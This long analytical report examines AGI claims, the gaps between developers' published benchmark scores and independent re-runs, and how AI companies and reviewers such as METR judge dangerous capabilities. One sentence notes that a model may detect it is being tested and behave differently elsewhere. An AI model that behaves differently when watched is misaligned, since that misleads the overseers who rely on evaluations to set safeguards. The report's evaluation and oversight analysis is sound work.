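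The evidence makes it plausible that Astra outperforms a typical skilled adult on most tasks done in text or on a computer. It doesn't establish that Astra matches humans on every ability in any one of the taxonomies, because nobody has published a full set of measurements. Huang's flat statement that AGI has arrived goes beyond the public evidence, unless he meant one of the weaker definitions.

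### Judging AGI claims by explicit criteria

In June 2026, before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a procedure for handling such disputes. It judges the definition behind a claim before anyone judges the system. Each definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** Would competent judges agree on whether a system had passed?
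- **Breadth:** Does it require ability in many different areas, fixed in advance?
- **Autonomy:** Does it say whether the system must act on its own?
- **Comparison:** Does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system must match?
- **Stability:** Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is supposed to reveal.

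The paper rates five kinds of definition and then applies them to a deliberately strong claim, that the AI of 2023–2025 was already AGI because it beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Kind of definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Was it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are accepted |
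| Does most paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Matches an educated adult's abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learns new skills efficiently (ARC) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The claim passes only under the definition with the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones argues that it sounds convincing because it uses the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition but is based only on selected tasks. That definition requires matching a well-educated adult across all ten abilities. The same criticism applies to many AGI claims.

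The September statements do even worse because neither Huang nor Brockman supplied a definition to rate. An audit would record that Nvidia sells chips for AI, that OpenAI sells Astra, and that no independent body certified either verdict. The statements could still be true, and Aguilera Briones says explicitly that having an interest in a definition doesn't invalidate it. But these findings would give journalists and regulators obvious follow-up questions.

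Some of the ratings are too generous. The test of an educated adult's abilities gets "high" for testability, although *A Definition of AGI* lets assessors choose their own questions. The ARC definition also gets "high", yet the foundation declined to call Astra AGI even though it nearly saturated the latest ARC benchmark. That may well be the right decision, but it means the definition has no stated passing mark. By Aguilera Briones's own rule, both ratings should probably be "partial".

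Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned every rating, and acknowledges that independent raters still need to try the procedure. Some of the evidence is already outdated. The "no" under the ARC definition relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25% in December 2026. The procedure can accommodate new results if someone reruns it.

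Even with perfect ratings, the procedure can't determine which definition to use. Aguilera Briones treats that choice as a public decision that accountable institutions should make openly. Where a contract or law depends on AGI, the parties could use the five criteria to define it before anyone knows which systems will meet the definition.

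## Developers' published scores compared with independent re-runs

Whichever definition of AGI people use, they usually apply it to scores published by the system's developer. The most direct way to check such a score is to rerun the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with one model from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025, and each was the best performer Epoch had tested from its developer.

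| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral endorsed. For the other seven, published scores are on average 1.1 points higher than those from independent re-runs.

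For each model, Epoch divided the difference between the developer's published score and its own score by the standard error of its own score, which measures how much that score could vary by chance. GPT-5's difference, for example, was 1.2 points, about half the standard error of 2.2. A difference has to reach about two standard errors to be statistically significant, and none was larger than one. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

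This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA Diamond, but the test could easily miss small ones. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, it could detect only gaps of about four to six points or more. The test is probably also too lenient, because standard errors of this size mostly reflect which 198 questions the benchmark happens to contain, and that affected both scores alike since Epoch and the developers used the same questions. Six of the seven scores reported by developers were higher than Epoch's. If true inflation were zero, six or more would be higher only about 6% of the time, so a small upward bias is plausible.

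GPQA Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to re-run, since each item is a question with four possible answers, but published and independent scores have still differed widely in at least one case. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. That gap would have failed the test, but the only Anthropic model in the comparison was a later one.

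### A database of paired scores

A larger study, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), compares 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks. Each pair is a developer's score and an outside evaluator's score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores are 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.51 to 6.55).

The project's methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the overall average, which is actually about 5 points. The page's example is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis.

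A typical pair of scores may still have a gap close to zero, because a few very large gaps pull up the average. If the pairs are independent, the width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the average is a poor guide to the gap for any particular score.

Sam Donahue ran the project alone as a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.13 for the difference in score inflation between American and Chinese developers, while the project's front page gives 0.29. Neither is statistically significant, but the mismatch suggests that the pages come from different versions of the analysis.

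A language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three data sources, and repeated the uncertain matches three times. Donahue's own audit lists 27 methodological problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. Matching errors could easily look like inflation. For example, if a developer's score at high reasoning effort were matched with an outside score at low effort, the developer's would be higher even though both were correct. The 5.0-point average is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the gap between published and outside scores, but a poor estimate of how much developers exaggerate.

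Other comparisons have also found both small and large gaps. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper about language models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word, includes re-runs of 18 scores published by the developers of competing models. The median difference was about two points, regardless of direction, but two coding scores differed by about 13. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and found differences above 5% in 94. They don't report whether developers' own scores were higher, and their 5% threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

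### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known large gap concerns o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 Epoch, which had developed the benchmark, published a score of about 10% from its own test of o3.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* gives two possible reasons for the difference in FrontierMath scores. The December score came from a prerelease version of the model, and the problem set had changed since then. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model more cost-efficient and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize also found the released model did much worse on reasoning tests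 than the December preview. This supports Zhou's explanation, since the changes to FrontierMath could not have affected ARC Prize's tests.

OpenAI may also have used more computing power per problem. Epoch had found a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which solved 11% of the problems in Epoch's test and 32% in OpenAI's. In comments quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on a different set of problems. OpenAI had also prompted o3-mini to use a Python programming tool. There seems to be no public breakdown of how much each factor contributed to either gap.

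The announcement attracted more suspicion when OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became known. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. OpenAI could train a model on those problems, but that would not easily explain the fall from 25% to 10%, because the released o3 would probably have benefited too. The 25% was more likely a genuine result for a system that customers couldn't use. Anyone who bought access to o3 because of that result would have expected a score about 2.5 times as high as the released model's.

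### Where the gaps come from

Anyone running a benchmark has to make many small decisions that its name doesn't settle. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give an early example. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, because different testers used different evaluation software. Epoch AI has measured or collected several other effects:

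| What changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | Averages from 74% to 80%, within chance variation |
| Harness | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Interface for sending requests | OpenAI models on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3 points, according to OpenAI |
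| Interface for sending requests | MiniMax's model on tau-bench (simulated customer service) | 23 points, according to MiniMax |

Prompts now make little difference to reasoning models' scores on simple question-and-answer tests. The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent, as the two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Many companies host open models, so outside evaluators also have to choose a host. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, and others returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment. These problems were more common with newer models, which outside evaluators want to test quickly.

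Most technical faults lower a score, so a fault in an independent re-run usually makes the developer's figure look inflated. In Epoch AI's own tests, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to put its answers in the required format. Batzner and colleagues re-ran some tests from HELM, a respected set of independent evaluations by Stanford researchers. On one reasoning test, HELM's official records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which scored zero. In the re-run, Pythia produced answers and scored slightly better.

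The worst faults in evaluation software can hide nearly all of a model's ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. One benchmark's software cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it was cut off before it reached an answer. Letting it finish and then reading only its final answer raised its score by 85.9 points.

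This is an extreme case from one field, and most faults distort scores far less. When Berriche and colleagues changed how the software extracted answers from the models' text, the median effect was 1.3 points and the maximum was 79.7. But even modest effects can change a ranking. After the researchers standardised the procedures, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

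Faults like these can skew a developer's comparisons in its own favor without any dishonesty. A company that sees its own model score 86 points below expectations will look for a bug, but it has much less reason to investigate when a competitor's model does badly.

Leaving out problems can also change a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 66.8% and 71.4%.

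### Computing effort and the best of several runs

Developers can often raise a score by spending more computing power on each question. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly. If it makes five independent attempts and gives the majority answer, its chance rises to 68%. Epoch considered whether developers had used this kind of voting to raise their GPQA scores, and found no evidence of it.

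Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". Such scores are useful for finding out what a model can do at its best, but customers may not use the best setting, which may differ from one test to another.

Taking the maximum also tends to overstate a model's ability because of random error. Suppose a model has the same true ability at four effort levels, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the four scores will be about two points too high on average, even if every run was honest. A re-run at the highest-scoring setting would tend to give a lower score. Developers could avoid this by choosing a setting in advance, or by using one set of runs to choose it and another to measure the score.

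### Prompts that flatter a model

Choosing among prompts can have the same effect as choosing among runs. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Many of them take a short instruction describing the task, and the usual leaderboard reports the result for just one instruction. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models on 11 datasets, with about 40 plausible instructions for each dataset.

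For most of the models, the reported score was above the median across these instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this prompt inflation and point out that it need not be deliberate. A developer who tries several prompts and reports the best score will usually overstate how well the model does with a typical prompt.

Prompt choice also deflated some reported scores. The BGE models' reported scores were near the bottom of the range on three tasks, apparently because the default instructions did not suit them. Users could therefore get better results than the leaderboard suggested, and trying even a few prompts could raise scores by up to ten points.

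The largest BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. When one model used its best prompts and its rivals used their worst, any of the six could come first. This second setup is unrealistic for a public leaderboard, where each developer controls only its own model's prompts. It is more relevant to a company's launch announcement, where the company may choose the settings for every model in the comparison.

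All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Leading chatbots are hundreds of times larger and may be less sensitive to prompt wording, as Epoch's test of gpt-oss suggests. The study shows that developers can inflate scores by choosing prompts, but it doesn't measure how much they do so for the best current models.

### Contamination

Independent re-runs can't detect contamination, which is training on test material and can raise a score a great deal. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Llama model with only 13 billion parameters reached roughly GPT-4's level on benchmarks such as MMLU after this kind of training.

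Liang and colleagues look for contamination by comparing a model's results on public benchmarks with its results on fresh, private ones. They automatically generate three kinds of private test question from recent research articles. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill a gap, or pick the passage that comes next. They use each set of questions once, publish it so that others can check the results, and generate a new set about every six months.

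For one public test and one private test in the same field, their measure is

S = 2(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the model's score on the public test and Q is its score on the private one. A model that scores 80% and 60% gets 2 × 20 / 140, or about 0.29. A model that does equally well on both gets zero.

A positive result doesn't prove contamination, because the private questions may be harder. They may also require different skills, since ordering the sentences of a mathematics paper is not the same as solving a mathematics problem. The measure is more useful for comparing several models on the same pair of tests. If most models drop by about 20 points and one drops by 40, that model's public score is more suspect.

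Liang and colleagues distinguish contamination from what they call biased overtraining, in which a developer trains a model heavily in the fields that benchmarks cover and neglects others. Such a model may really have the ability a benchmark tests, so a fresh test in the same field could confirm its score, but it would be a mistake to treat that score as evidence of general ability. To detect biased overtraining, they measure how much a model's scores vary across private tests in different fields.

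Contamination also becomes more likely over time. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that a fixed set of test questions has a shelf life of only six to twelve months, and proposes giving every score an expiry date. Using the same period for every benchmark would be crude, because a private one may stay clean for years while a popular public one may leak within weeks. But a date would at least remind readers that a new model's score on an old test may mean less than its predecessor's.

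### Choosing the benchmarks and the rivals

A developer can also mislead by choosing which scores to publish. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives several examples from 2024. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it reported 86.8% on MMLU against 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure was OpenAI's own, but it dated from March 2023, and OpenAI had since released the improved GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan found scores for both models. Anthropic did mention in a footnote that other researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4.

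OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o gave its MMLU score as 88.7%. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, while its rivals had been tested without this technique. Under the rivals' conditions, it scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed how it had tested GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the rivals had been tested differently. The announcement also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks from Anthropic's announcement. Chan suspected that GPT-4o had done worse than Opus on the other four, although he had no direct evidence.

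Developers still often compare their models with competitors' using scores obtained under different conditions. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only eight development teams had re-run the competing models under a single setup. Twenty-two reports included scores copied from elsewhere, and eight included any third-party evaluation.

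Türkoğlu drew the reports at random from 64 eligible ones published from 2020 onwards. Two language models extracted the information, and a third resolved differences between them. A script checked that the supporting quotations were real, but no human checked the results. The two models' answers matched fairly well on these particular questions, so the counts are probably about right. The sample left out AI models that had no linked technical report, and those are likely to be less well documented.

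Copying scores is often reasonable, because a team may have no access to a rival's model or no budget to test it. But readers then can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the way each developer tested its own model. Türkoğlu recommends that reports at least mark copied scores.

### False scores and favourable ones

A score is false if the model didn't achieve it under the stated conditions. Many disputed scores are true but come from unusually favourable conditions, such as extra computing power or a carefully chosen prompt. Developers can also report selectively, leaving out unfavourable results even when every score they publish is accurate.

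It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, later said that the results had been "fudged", according to Forlini. If the internal version did earn the scores, they were accurate for that version but misattributed to the public model. The published GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was only 2.8 points above Epoch's, so a close match on one benchmark doesn't show that a developer's other results are sound.

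Forlini also compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch page and found that several numbers had changed within hours:

| Measure | Model | First version | Later version | By 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

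OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some other changes raised the scores of Anthropic's models, which fits hurried corrections better than a plan to favour Astra. But for a while the page showed Astra almost 20 points ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics, up from about 10 in the first version, and anyone who copied the scores then would have recorded the larger gap.

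In one of the changes, OpenAI raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The higher score was true but could mislead readers about how well the version on sale would perform.

Repeating a test with the developer's exact settings can expose a false score. Repeating it with the settings customers get can show how much the score depended on favourable conditions. Neither can expose selective reporting, because outsiders would need to find out what the developer chose not to publish.

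Developers rarely publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests exactly. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both a developer and an outsider had reported results. In their database, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of this information on average. Reuel and a Stanford colleague also told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanied its release, did not give the number of questions in OpenAI's hallucination test.

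### Small inflation and misleading headlines

A developer can create an impressive lead by choosing which benchmarks to publish, even if every score is exact. Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the difference between their scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of five points. If one developer publishes only the six benchmarks on which its model does best relative to the other, its average lead will be between five and six points. Independent re-runs would confirm every published score, but the claim that its model is better would still be wrong.

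One model's lead over another is often smaller than the inflation in Epoch's study. Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 by 0.4 points on MMLU, while average inflation on GPQA Diamond was 1.1 points for the seven models with developer-reported scores. Because inflation varies between models, and by a lot in SPAR's data, it can change their ranking. A company can take first place just because it was slightly luckier than its rivals or scored itself slightly more generously.

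Small differences also matter more near the ends of a scale. Astra's hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%. That drop of 2.2 percentage points is about the size of the variation OpenAI considers normal, but it could have been reported in a headline as the model hallucinating half as often.

The same applies when someone converts benchmark scores into a position on a capability scale. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 0.1, inflating a score from 50% to 55% makes a model look two points more capable, while inflating it from 90% to 95% adds 7.5 points, more than the five points that separated Claude Fable 5.2 from GPT-6 Astra. Combining many benchmarks into an index would dilute an error on any one of them, but not a tendency to inflate most of them.

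Average inflation can also be measured only for results that somebody has checked. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark in their database had a score from only one party. That party was often an independent leaderboard, but developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agentic tests are among those most sensitive to the harness, and companies increasingly rely on them to show that their models can do real work.

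## Developers' judgements of what their own systems can do

AI developers publish claims about their own systems, such as "this model could not replace one of our researchers", based on a mixture of tests, expert opinion and staff surveys. Outsiders can't re-run these judgements as they could a benchmark, and much of the evidence stays inside the company, even when the claim helps to determine which safeguards a model gets.

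### Ruling a capability out

A safety framework is a company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. It usually sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards when a model crosses them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarce skills limit the development of new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

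The simplest way to show that a model is below a capability threshold is to test it on something easier. If it fails, it almost certainly lacks the more demanding capability. But a pass is only weak evidence that the model has that capability, and the evidence gets weaker as models improve. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could replace a researcher, and that any model able to do so would pass a certain coding test 99% of the time. If models that can't replace a researcher pass half the time, a failure cuts the 20% to 0.5%, and a pass raises it to 33%. If models that can't replace a researcher pass 95% of the time, a pass raises it only to 21%. Results are also harder to interpret when a model detects signs that it is being tested, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

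When tests can no longer rule out a capability, companies turn to experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of a biology exercise that Anthropic ran for its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. Unless Anthropic specifies one, it can judge each new set of results to fall just short.

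Developers can also use their judgement to override a test result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but they don't rule out the capability.

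OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes preliminary evidence in August that GPT-6 Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. The company restricted work on the model to more secure research environments before deciding whether it had them.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its standard was the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, known internally as an L4. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't do that job, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Most of its tests of autonomous work were already saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the process in detail.

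The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Eleven people chose it, and Anthropic then contacted the five who had not. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

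That was not quite true, because one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the original version of its review. In fact, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The bigger problem is that "below 50%" is a very weak statement about a dangerous capability. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 2% would have given the same answers as fifteen who each put it at 45%. METR suggested adding a "below 1%" option or letting people enter any percentage.

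The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If one in five answers on each side came from a misunderstanding, checking the five higher answers would correct one mistake and leave about two among the other eleven. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also criticised the survey's wording, which told staff that their answers were a main input for ruling the threshold in or out and, in the key table, asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

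METR's last major objection was to the standard itself. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress might speed up enormously without the model fully replacing anyone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded METR. Anthropic acknowledged that the method was reaching its limits and expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

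### How well people judge AI's help

In the same survey, employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one person said 700%, leaving out that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

METR had a particular reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. It also asked the developers to estimate AI's effect before and after.

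| | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The trial is too old to be good evidence about current tools. Its finding about self-assessment is harder to dismiss, because the developers had just done the work and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They estimated that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody has shown that the error is still that large, but if it is, developers would report a real speed-up of 1.3 times as roughly a doubling.

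METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but reported in February that the new data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it struggled to time people who ran several AI agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR still believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier.

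In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had increased it by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group in the study, possibly because they knew about the trial. METR also suspected that some of the highest estimates were exaggerated.

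Counting output instead of asking people avoids this bias but introduces others. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

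A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with everything else held constant. Eight times as much code then doubles output. If half of that code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by a factor of only about 1.6.

Staff surveys could still be useful if companies designed them better, because staff know things about their work that counts of code miss. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts an estimate that Anthropic's Mythos model made employees four times more productive. It suggests that well-informed employees would put the effect closer to that of people simply working 1.5 times faster. But it also considers careful surveys of employees, managers and leaders among the best methods available now.

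### When the threshold is close

In July 2026 Anthropic still judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. But METR's point about acceleration was becoming more important. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than twofold.

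*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in its private report than in its public statement. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic's own figures did.

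In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The same day, METR published a much deeper study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Most are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and all compare recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

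| Analysis | Recent rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These data can't show whether a company has reached a threshold of twofold acceleration. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplied the pace by 1.8. A company could therefore meet a threshold that counts all acceleration but miss one that counts only AI's share.

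Anthropic had faced this problem with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic concluded that AI was not responsible, partly because it could trace the gains to human researchers' advances. Although Anthropic was best placed to judge the cause, it also had the most to lose from finding that AI was responsible.

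The disagreement continued with Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model did not trigger its threshold for automated research, days after METR had estimated a near doubling. Cotra of METR also thought that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in comments included in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR's assessment of the model itself was milder. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

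Outside experts have made mistakes too. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Unlike the developers in the 2025 trial, who had overestimated AI's help, these forecasters seem to have underestimated it.

### Self-declared research milestones

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no required success rate or limit on human direction, so OpenAI had to decide for itself what counted as meeting it.

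Much of the supporting data concerned how heavily staff used AI. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human. The number of experiments per researcher was at a record high, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help in one of the main support channels. This shows that researchers found the agents useful, but heavily used agents may still need constant correction.

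OpenAI's more direct evidence came from an AI classifier, which judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could matter a lot. For example, if 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an intern, but it falls short of completing several days' work unsupervised.

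In its second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400. Performance varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs and a 75% failure rate for writing the code that serves models to users.

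Such large differences make the average sensitive to what researchers delegate. If agents did only those two kinds of work and monitoring made up 39% of the tasks, their overall success rate would be 46%. Raising monitoring to 60% would lift it to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers may also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. A fixed set of tasks would separate changes in the agents from changes in the work they are given, but it would be less representative of what researchers do.

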